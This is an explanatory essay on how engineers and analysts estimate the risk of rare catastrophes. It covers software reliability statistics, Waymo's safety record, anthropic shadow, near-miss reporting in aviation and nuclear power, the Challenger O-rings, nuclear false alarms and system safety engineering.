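Aviation rules require catastrophic failures of an airliner's critical systems to be rarer than one per billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. That figure is for one system, and an airliner has many. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to show that a system met the requirement, which would take about 340,000 years if they tested a single copy.

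In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that if a system met that target exactly, testers running one copy should expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would still be 114 years, and they thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

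Fixing the faults that testers find often improves a program's reliability quickly at first, but later gains can be too slow to avoid these waits. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs early on and on fewer than 0.1% after programmers had removed six bugs. The two engineers fitted a trend to these figures and estimated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach their target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

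The slowdown probably happens because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. Testers soon remove these, and the faults that remain are harder to find and each matter less. Littlewood and Strigini cite IBM data on large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. To be confident that it hasn't, testers have to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

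Some systems can be tested enough because they rarely have to act and each test is short. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, if a program handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to about 16 months. This doesn't help with a flight-control program, which handles ten or more inputs a second. It might help with a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong. Under British guidelines at the time, engineers were never to assume that such software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 realistic tests without a failure would support that figure, which is manageable if each test is short. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at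 least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

### Even odds

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but people deciding whether to keep using a system usually want to know how likely it is to keep working. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics to estimate this, treating a probability as a degree of belief and updating it as evidence arrives.

Suppose testers know nothing about a program beforehand and treat every possible failure rate λ as equally plausible. The chance of running for *t*₀ hours without a failure is e^(−λ*t*₀), so after a clean run of that length they should give less weight to high rates, in proportion to that expression. Averaging the chance of surviving a further *t* hours over all the rates, weighted in this way, gives

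chance of a further *t* hours without failure = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of lasting another 10,000 is 1 in 11, and testers can be 99% confident only about the next ten hours. To have even odds that it will run for a billion hours without failing, they would first have to test it for that long without a failure.

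Statisticians can argue about whether this is the right way to represent knowing nothing. With these starting beliefs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3/*t*₀, the same as under the rule of three. Littlewood and Strigini expected other reasonable starting beliefs to change the results by less than a factor of ten, which makes little difference when the evidence falls short by a factor of a million.

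### Driverless cars

Cars have a much easier standard to meet than airliners. In 2013, there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers. This figure follows from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars' safety by test-driving them before release.

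Since then, Google's project has become Waymo, a driverless taxi company, and has built up the miles mostly by carrying passengers. In June 2026, Waymo reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver through the end of March. Its updated total through the end of June is 271.3 million. That is about 50 million miles in three months, more than twice what RAND's imaginary fleet would cover in a year.

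Waymo's figures imply that its cars were in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 58. Chance can't plausibly explain such a gap. Even after accounting for the uncertainty that comes with so few Waymo crashes, the reduction is probably at least 85%, provided the comparison with human drivers is fair. Crashes in which any airbag inflated were down by 82%, and that figure is less subject to chance because there were many more of them.

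The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. Human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles at the 2013 national rate, so even a record with no deaths would have fallen just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. Waymo's record does include a death. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo car and killed someone in another vehicle. That crash is weak evidence of how well the Waymo car drove, but counting it as a failure raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

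Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's total also combines many versions of its software and hardware, so the version on the road today has a much shorter record. Waymo replies that road safety researchers routinely pool versions. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how many injuries the technology has prevented so far, but it is less reassuring about a fault in the next update, which could reach every car at once.

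Kalra and Paddock were right that this evidence would not exist before release. Regulators could let Waymo gather it on public roads because people could still stop the service or fix the cars after a single crash, however bad.

### Records that only survivors can read

A clean record is harder to interpret if an accident would have killed everyone who could record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people looking at their own past will systematically underestimate such dangers. Observers exist only where no catastrophe has wiped them out, so the histories they can study contain fewer lethal events than histories in general. Ćirković and colleagues use "anthropic shadow" to mean the part of the range of possible events that this hides from observers.

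The paper's example is an enormous volcanic eruption with a 50% chance of happening in a given period and a 90% chance of killing everyone if it does. If 200 planets faced this risk, the volcano would on average erupt on 100 of them and kill everyone on 90. That would leave 110 planets with people on them, 10 of which had an eruption in their past. Survivors would therefore find an eruption in the history of about 9% of the surviving planets, although it happened on 50% of all the planets. If they took that 9% as the chance of an eruption, their estimate would be too low by a factor of 5.5.

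The gap widens as the event becomes deadlier. If eruptions always killed everyone, no one alive anywhere would find one in their planet's past, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should put no trust in historical estimates of events certain to cause extinction. They expect the bias to affect estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares, to the extent that those estimates rely on traces left on Earth. Evidence from beyond Earth can avoid the bias. For example, astronomers can count the asteroids now in the sky, and that count doesn't depend on whether Earth has escaped past impacts.

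Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, had already applied similar reasoning to events that could destroy the Earth or even the observable universe. Life has lasted nearly four billion years, but if intelligent observers take that long to evolve, they will always find that life has lasted that long, however frequent such catastrophes are. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date of the Earth's formation. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe could stop them from forming. Because the Earth formed as late as about nine billion years after the Big Bang, they concluded that such events happen less than about once in a billion years.

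### Should survivors correct for the shadow?

Critics accept that survivors see fewer catastrophes than happen, but deny that survivors should therefore raise their estimates of the risk. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this correction ignores survival itself, which is evidence that the danger is small.

Suppose that people look back over 11 periods and find exactly one eruption, and that each eruption had a 90% chance of killing everyone. They consider two possible values for the chance of an eruption in each period: 1 in 11, which is the rate in their record, and 1 in 2, which they get by correcting for the anthropic shadow (survivors see fewer eruptions because most eruptions leave no survivors).

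| | If the chance is 1 in 11 | If the chance is 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 9.9% | 39% |
| Both happen | 3.9% | 0.05% |

Among survivors, finding a single eruption is about four times as likely if the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 as it is if the chance is 1 in 11, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But survival is about 280 times less likely at 1 in 2. Together, survival and the single eruption favour 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1. This ratio doesn't depend on how deadly eruptions are, because the one recorded eruption had the same 10% chance of sparing life on either hypothesis.

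The essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion using Russian roulette. Someone picks one of two guns at random, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000, then pulls the trigger and survives. In a second round, keeping the same gun gives them about a 99.8% chance of surviving again, while switching gives them about 0.2%. If survival were no evidence of which gun they had picked, they would have no reason to prefer either one.

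Someone defending the correction could reply that people can never observe their own absence, so their existence shouldn't count as evidence. Thomas answers by imagining a Martian who studies the Earth and would be alive whatever had happened there. She can treat the Earth's survival as evidence. He argues that a person on Earth with the same information should reach the same estimate, because being on Earth adds no relevant information. The disagreement depends on how people should reason about their own place in the world, which philosophers haven't settled. *Against Anthropic Shadow* finds that the correction can work if there are very many inhabited planets and people compare themselves only with observers at the same point in history, but it finds no good reason to limit the comparison that way.

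The critics seem to have the stronger case, at least when survival was in doubt. If they are right, people can use the rule of three even for events that would have killed them. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, so the rule puts the natural risk of extinction below about 1 in 67,000 a year, or 0.15% a century. Thomas applies the same reasoning to a 2019 study by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. If the risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long.

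None of this helps much with dangers that people have only recently created. Our ancestors' survival is no evidence about nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, because neither existed then. The main difficulty with these dangers is their short record, whether or not we should also correct for the fact that only survivors can look back on it.

### Evidence from outside the record

To show that a failure is very rare without waiting thousands of years, people need some other reason to believe it. Littlewood and Strigini's calculation lets testers include what they already believe about the system from its design, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. If testers can run the system for only a thousand hours and want even odds that it will run for a million without failing, they essentially have to believe in those odds before they begin.

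Engineers can sometimes justify strong beliefs of this kind. They can build a bridge to carry several times its expected load because they understand how stress affects steel. Software has no simple equivalent, since a program can fail on one unusual combination of inputs and work on others that look harder. A mathematical proof can rule out classes of error, but it applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

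A developer's history with similar products also provides evidence, but this evidence is weaker than it appears. Suppose a method has produced *n* sufficiently reliable systems in *n* attempts, and nothing else is known about it. Under a standard assumption of ignorance, the chance that the next system will also be sufficiently reliable is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). That chance is 92% after ten successes and reaches 99% only after 98 successes. The calculation also assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

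Simulation can also add evidence about events too rare to count. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of crash that people cause, but it can't reveal a kind that only driverless cars would cause.

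Conservative Bayesian methods are designed to use an accident-free record as evidence without overstating what it proves. Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues described one such method in 2011. Assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend, and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else.

For example, suppose assessors are 90% sure that a design has no fault capable of causing a catastrophe, but have no idea how often such a fault would cause a failure if it existed. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is about 97% in the worst case, compared with 50% for someone who started with no knowledge of the design. For another 10,000 hours, the figures are about 93% and 9%. If the assessors were only 50% sure to begin with, their worst-case figure for the next 1,000 hours would fall to about 83%.

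Over a very long future, the guarantee falls back towards the original 90%, because a fault rare enough to escape the test may still appear eventually. The assessors also need evidence for the 90%, which the calculation can't supply. For a new version of a familiar machine, they can look at how often careful reviews of earlier versions missed a serious fault, but they have no such history for the first machine of its kind.

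## How much can be learned from near misses?

In late 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, which had no way to share the information with other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood air traffic control in the same way and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board (NASA, 2021).

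A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not. The United flight was one, though in an accident record it was an ordinary safe landing. Where accidents are too rare or too harmful to learn from, people can study near misses instead. Near misses are usually much more common, because most accidents require several things to go wrong together. Suppose crews misread an instruction once in 10,000 flights, and one in a hundred of these mistakes ends in a crash. An airline that makes 100,000 flights will probably have no crash but about ten near misses, enough to show that the instruction is confusing.

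Learning from near misses works only if they follow part of the causal path that would lead to the catastrophe. Someone also has to notice them and have a reason to report them.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Pilots may have good reason to keep quiet about a near miss, since the mistake is often their own. In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and can suspend a pilot's licence, set up a scheme for reporting safety problems. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the scheme received no reports in six months. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that someone else had to receive the reports, and proposed NASA, which could not punish anyone.

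The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, with the FAA paying for it and NASA running it. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything they think made a flight less safe. Analysts read the reports, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* puts their combined flying time at more than 175,000 hours. If the analysts find a hazard, they alert someone who can correct it. They also publish a newsletter and a public database.

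The rules give people a selfish reason to report. A regulation quoted by NASA (2016) bars the FAA from using a report to penalise anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will generally waive the penalty for someone who broke the rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days. NASA removes the identifying details, returns a strip from the top of the form as proof of filing and destroys the original, according to Boldmethod, a pilot-training site. The system had received more than 1.3 million reports by May 2017 (NASA, 2017).

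These reports are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution about statistics based only on the number of reports. If reports of a mistake double, pilots may be making it twice as often, or they may just be more willing to admit it. The system also misses anything that crews don't notice.

### How close did the reactor come?

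Nuclear plants in the United States have less choice about what to report. The law requires them to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) when a safety function fails or a plant departs from the terms of its licence. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, says compliance is virtually absolute because the NRC keeps permanent inspectors at every plant and the penalties are severe.

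Since 1979, the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme has used these reports to estimate how close each event came to core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and breaks down. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes two calculations. One is for events that disturb the plant, such as a loss of outside power. Analysts treat the disturbance as certain, because it happened, and estimate the chance that enough of the remaining protections would have failed for the core to be damaged.

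Suppose a plant loses outside power. With invented figures, both emergency generators fail together once in 100 times, the pumps that can run without them fail once in 20, and the crew fails to restore power in time once in two. The chance of core damage by this route is then

1 × 1/100 × 1/20 × 1/2 = 1/4,000.

A computer model of the plant adds up the chances for all the routes it includes.

The other calculation is for equipment that was broken for a while without any disturbance. Analysts estimate how much the fault raised the risk while it lasted, which is roughly

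(risk per year with the fault − normal risk per year) × years the fault lasted.

If a broken pump raises the annual risk of core damage from 1 in 100,000 to 9 in 100,000 for three months, the added risk is 2 in 100,000. The NRC generally calls an event a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

In August 2020, a windstorm with gusts of perhaps 130 miles per hour damaged all six outside power connections at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down and both emergency generators supplied power. Debris then clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water supply, and operators had to bypass the strainer. They restored outside power after about 25 hours, and the core was not damaged. NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) puts the chance of core damage at 8 in 10,000. About 35%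 of that comes from the most likely route, in which both generators and both high-pressure pumps fail and operators can't restore power within half an hour.

The result depends heavily on the model. If the model had left out the portable backup equipment kept at the plant, the estimate would have been about ten times higher. The analysts had little experience of how reliable that equipment was, so they assumed that it failed three times as often as permanent equipment. NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* gives their preliminary estimate for the whole event as 1 in 1,000. The revision lowered that estimate just enough that the event no longer counted as a significant precursor.

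Even rough estimates can show a danger that an accident record would miss. The NRC's list of significant precursors includes a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling, and the NRC puts the chance of core damage at 40%. It gives 30% for a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California. The listed estimates from 1973 until the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 add up to about 0.9. By this measure, nearly one core-damage accident was to be expected from these events, although none of them damaged a core. Analysts calculated this only later, because the programme began a few months after the accident.

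Sattison reports that the first study reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, found 169 precursors and estimated a rate of 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). The same method gave a rate about 14 times lower for 1980 and 1981, which he attributes partly to more reliable systems and added protections. He thinks it would be wrong to infer a longer trend from the programme's results, because the models and selection rules have changed so much.

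Precursors have since become rarer. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 in the ten years to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them account for about 65% of the total risk, so the NRC has to study the worst near misses one by one, as airlines do with crashes.

### A stuck valve in Ohio

On 24 September 1977, a false signal cut off part of the water supply at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam but stuck open. Cooling water was escaping from the reactor, but the operators' gauge showed the level rising because it measured the water in a separate tank, the pressuriser, so they cut back the emergency cooling the reactor needed. After about 20 minutes someone closed a backup valve, and no serious harm followed. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full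 power.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported in October 1979, found that several people had understood the danger more than a year before the accident. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactors at both plants, wrote in an internal memo that at full power the same event might well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An analysis by an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, also reached both the manufacturer and the NRC, but nobody told the companies running the plants what their operators should do.

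On 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. They saw the water level rising and cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak went on for more than two hours, and much of the core was destroyed. The commission concluded that the core would have survived if the operators had left the emergency cooling running, even with the valve stuck open.

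The near miss at Davis-Besse followed almost the same path as the later accident. People noticed it and some reported it, but organisations that could have passed the warning on did not. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the sociologist Barry Turner studied how warnings fail. *Disaster Incubation*, Chris Ansell's summary of this work, lists among the causes that nobody passes bad news up to senior managers and that a warning doesn't fit any category people already use. The NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid little attention to small leaks like this one.

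The NRC now estimates that the chance of core damage at Davis-Besse that day was 1 in 1,000, the lowest level that counts as significant. That figure applies to one event in a reactor at low power, so it would have been a poor guide to how much other plants could learn from the event.

### The DC-10's cargo door

In June 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew open over Windsor, Ontario. The air in the hold rushed out, and the pressure in the cabin above partly collapsed the floor, damaging the control cables that ran through it. The captain had practised in a simulator how to steer with the engines, and he landed in Detroit with all 67 people alive.

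The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a baggage handler had forced the door's handle shut although the latches were not fully engaged. It recommended a design in which nobody could close the handle unless the door was locked, and vents to equalise the pressure so that the floor wouldn't collapse if the door opened. The FAA could have made changes compulsory, but it agreed with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, to leave them to service bulletins, which airlines did not have to follow. McDonnell Douglas offered some changes to the lock, including a small window for checking it, but did not add the vents.

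Two weeks after Windsor, Dan Applegate, an engineer at the fuselage subcontractor Convair, wrote a memo predicting that more cargo doors would open and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. His superiors did not pass the warning on to McDonnell Douglas, partly because they feared having to pay for the repairs.

On 3 March 1974, the same door blew open on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 shortly after it left Paris. The aircraft was almost full, the floor collapsed and the pilots lost control. All 346 people on board died. McDonnell Douglas's records wrongly listed one of the changes to the lock as made before delivery. The French investigators concluded that the danger had been clear since Windsor and that nobody had effectively corrected it. After the crash, the FAA made changes compulsory.

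In *The gift of failure*, Carroll and Fahlbruch (2011) distinguish between analysing an event and learning from it, which requires people to act differently as well as understand more. They describe the gap between an analysis and its implementation as large and poorly understood. The Windsor investigators identified the faulty lock and the weak floor within weeks, so further research would not have helped much. McDonnell Douglas had already seen a door blow open and a floor collapse in a ground test in 1970, before the aircraft carried passengers.

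### When luck looks like skill

Near misses can also make people less careful. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, students and NASA staff judged a fictional manager who had skipped checks on a spacecraft to save time. Everyone read about the same decisions, but with one of three endings: the mission went well, a flaw appeared but the spacecraft survived because the Sun happened to be in the right place, or the same flaw destroyed the mission. People who read about the near miss rated the manager about as highly as those who read about the success, and higher than those who read about the failure.

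In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on when a storm was forecast. Some had learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. These participants were more willing to drive on, although everyone had the same information about the odds of damage. The same odds felt less dangerous to them, though they didn't seem to think damage was less likely.

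Becoming more confident after surviving is sometimes reasonable. If people didn't know whether a storm would wreck a rover 5% or 40% of the time, three undamaged trips would favour the lower figure by about four to one. But if they already knew the odds, they would learn nothing about the next trip from three lucky ones. In the spacecraft story, the escape should have made people more worried, because it revealed a flaw they would not otherwise have known about.

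How people describe a near miss also affects how others respond to it. In a 2012 study of decisions about hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took fewer precautions after hearing that earlier storms had done them no harm. The effect disappeared if the account made clear how close the damage had come. An incident report should therefore describe the accident that nearly happened and the luck that prevented it.

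James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz had already explained why near misses are so ambiguous, in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991). A pilot's narrow escape from a collision is evidence both that collisions are a real threat and that pilots can avoid them, and an airline could reasonably learn either lesson. March and his colleagues suggest that organisations with little experience can learn more from it by examining each event in detail, from several points of view, and by considering what else could easily have happened. They treat the actual event as one draw from many possible outcomes, which is also the idea behind the NRC's calculations. But they warn that people can agree on an incorrect interpretation, and a few vivid events make this easier.

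### Getting used to damage

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the space shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. Engineers had designed the joints so that the gas would never reach the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that it had burned part of one. They investigated, decided that the damage was within a safe limit and kept flying the shuttle. When they found worse damage after later flights, they analysed and accepted that too.

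The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). A group finds a departure from what it expected, explains it, and treats it as acceptable from then on. The next departure can be slightly larger and still seem small, because the group judges it against the last one. Vaughan found that engineers and managers had mostly followed the rules, although many people had blamed managers for knowingly breaking safety rules to keep to the launch schedule. She found that the danger had grown through a series of decisions that each seemed reasonable at the time.

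The evening before *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting because the cold might stiffen the rings. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The next morning a joint failed and all seven astronauts died.

Earlier flights had provided better evidence than anyone used that evening. The engineers had looked mainly at flights with damaged rings, which had launched in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights. Rings had been damaged on 3 of the 20 flights launched at 66°F or above and on all 4 launched at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage. Investigators can overlook this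 kind of pattern if they study near misses without comparing them with cases where nothing went wrong.

On one flight gas had burned a third of the way through a ring, and NASA had treated the damage as reassuring, describing it as a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, objected that the rings weren't supposed to burn at all, so any burning showed that engineers did not understand the joint. In 2003 insulating foam damaged the wing of the shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up, killing seven more astronauts. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

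### Cost pressure and hidden violations

NASA's engineers could see the burned rings, but Rasmussen describes how work can become more dangerous without visible damage. Workers usually have some freedom in how they do a job. Managers push them towards cheaper methods, and the workers look for easier ones. As they try small variations, these pressures gradually move their normal practice towards the limit of what is safe, even if nobody intends it. If they cross the limit and can't go back, there may be an accident.

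Independent protections can hide this drift, just as they hide broken equipment. Suppose a plant has three protections, each of which fails once in 100 times, and needs them ten times a year. If they fail independently, an accident should happen about once in 100,000 years. If workers stop maintaining one of them to save money and it no longer works, an accident should happen about once in 1,000 years, which is a hundred times as often. The plant will probably run for decades without an accident either way, and the savings are immediate. Another department may then neglect a second protection for the same reason, without either department knowing what the other has done. In that case, the plant can expect an accident about every ten years.

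Widening a safety margin may not help for long, because people tend to use it up. Rasmussen thinks safety campaigns can counter cost pressure, but only while they continue. He prefers to make the limits visible and let people practise working near them. The NRC's calculation for broken equipment helps make the limits visible, since it counts a failed protection as an event even if nothing else went wrong.

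### False alarms of nuclear war

On 9 November 1979, screens at the US air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. The military built a separate site for tests, but this addressed only one cause of false alarms, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced more.

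On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. He doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new system. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

Analysts draw opposite conclusions from these events. Bruno Tertrais, a French defence analyst, reviewed the known cases in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017) and found that the safeguards had generally worked and that nuclear war had never been as close as people often say. In 1979 officers compared independent sources of information, as they were supposed to. If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors might still have waited for radar to confirm it. Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, was much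 less reassured. His book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) used military records to show that American nuclear forces had a longer history of dangerous incidents than outsiders had known. Some safeguards had themselves caused problems, and the organisations involved had reasons to play down their failures.

Survival alone can't show how likely a false alarm is to lead to a launch. Suppose someone had to decide whether to believe each of ten false alarms, and none led to a launch. The chance of a launch in each such case could still be as high as 26%, by the method behind the rule of three. To estimate it better, analysts would need to know how reliable each later safeguard was, much as the NRC estimates the chance that a generator will start. Engineers can test a generator by starting it hundreds of times, but an exercise can't show what leaders would do if they believed that missiles were about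 to land.

Both governments had reasons to hide their false alarms, and the public learned of Petrov's only in the 1990s, so outsiders can't be sure how many there were or what kinds are missing from the list. The known cases also differ in how closely they resemble the way a war might start. In 1979 American officers had no particular reason to expect an attack, which made the warning easier to doubt. Relations were much worse at the time of Petrov's alarm, which came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. A false alarm on a quiet day may resemble the incident at Davis-Besse, where the reactor was running at only 9% power. The same alarm during a war between nuclear-armed states would be a harder test of the safeguards, and there is very little experience of that.

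## How do engineers make a system safe before its first failure?

In the early 1960s, the US Air Force put 71 Atlas F nuclear missiles into service in underground silos. Within 18 months, four of them had blown up in their silos during tests. One exploded because the designers of the silo's lift had planned only for raising a fuelled missile to fire it. If a crew raised a missile and didn't fire it, they had to lower it with the fuel still on board. The first crew to try this got the missile to within five feet of the bottom before it fell. The explosion turned the 40-foot-wide silo into a hole about 100 feet wide.

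In *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, Leveson (2003), an engineer at MIT, uses these losses to explain why the American military stopped relying on fly-fix-fly. The Air Force had long tolerated accidents. Between 1952 and 1966 it lost 7,715 aircraft, and 8,547 people died. It blamed most of these accidents on the pilots, but missiles had no pilots, and investigators traced many of the missile losses to poor design, operation and management. Making the Atlas F safe would have cost so much that the Air Force retired it and hurried its successor, Minuteman, into service.

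*The History of System Safety*, a textbook chapter, says that fly-fix-fly worked best with low, slow aircraft. It was expensive for missiles, and the Defense Department considered it unacceptable for nuclear weapons. The alternative was *system safety*, in which engineers look for hazards and design them out before anyone uses the system. The Minuteman missile was the first weapon whose contract required a formal system safety programme. From 1969, the department required one for everything it bought.

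### Why airlines could keep fly-fix-fly

Leveson compares four industries that developed their safety methods separately after the Second World War, and thinks the methods differ mostly because the industries faced different problems. Aircraft makers trace each hazard to particular components, set reliability targets for them, add backups and correct the design after accidents. Those corrections remain useful because each airliner is much like the one before. She says that when makers introduced something new, such as computerised flight controls, accident rates rose on those aircraft and pilots began to make different kinds of mistake.

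Nuclear engineers also change their designs slowly, but they rely on several independent barriers and on being able to shut the reactor down, whereas a pilot can't make an aircraft safe in flight by switching it off. In the chemical industry, much of the pressure for safety came from insurers. The main hazards (fire, explosion and toxic release) had stayed the same for so long that companies could write their experience into codes. Chemical engineers often analysed hazards only after they had designed or even built the plant, when the only affordable remedy was to add protective equipment.

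Designers of missiles and spacecraft kept using new technology and had few chances to test it, so experience from one project was a poor guide to the next. In 1999, a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit, a loss of more than $1.2 billion. Analysts had considered only problems from earlier launches. They rated the preparation of certain software values as low risk because it had not gone wrong before, but a mistake in that step helped cause the failure.

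Work on system safety starts early in a project. In *An Introduction to System Safety*, Leveson estimates that engineers make 70 to 90% of safety-related design decisions in the first stages. They have little to measure at that point, so they have to rely on judgement, but they can still remove a hazard cheaply.

Engineers also have to look for accidents in which nothing breaks. At a chemical plant in England, a computer controlled both the catalyst going into a reactor and the water that cooled it. Its programmers had been told that if anything went wrong, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control where it was. One day the computer had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water when a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and left the water running slowly. The reactor overheated and released its contents into the air.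 Every part had worked as specified, so more reliable parts would not have helped. If anyone had foreseen the sequence, they could have prevented it by having the computer open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

### Working back from the loss

Engineers use hazard analysis to find such sequences in advance. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) illustrates it with a fictional missile defense system similar to the real American one.

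The analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent, some of which can be easy to miss. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, an engineering guide, gives the example of a lawnmower. Its maker may think first of injuries to the user, but a loose blade could also kill a passer-by. For the missile system, the losses include any deaths from an interceptor launched by mistake.

Next they look for hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. One hazard is that the launch station is ready to accept a launch order when there is no threat. The station becomes ready when the fire-control computer sends it a command called Fire Enable.

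The analysts then work out how the computer could send the Fire Enable command at the wrong time. It should do so only if an operator has authorised firing and the system is tracking at least one active target. Operators can choose the rules for dropping old targets from the active list, such as a time limit without radar contact. If they switch off all the rules, old targets stay on the list, and an accidental authorisation is enough to send the command. The analysts also found that Fire Enable and the command that cancels it use different channels, so a delayed Fire Enable could arrive after its cancellation, and the launch station would treat it as current.

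For each cause, the engineers set a constraint that the design must satisfy. They could deal with old targets by requiring the computer to drop every target once its predicted impact time has passed, whatever the operators have selected. They could deal with delays by numbering the commands and making the launch station ignore any that arrive out of order. They then check that the design satisfies the constraints by inspecting it and trying to produce the dangerous sequence, and they check again whenever someone changes the system.

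Leveson stresses that the person or computer controlling a system relies on a model of what the system is doing, and that this model can be wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, wrongly believed that the relief valve had closed. Analysts therefore also ask what information each controller gets and what would happen if that information were late or false.

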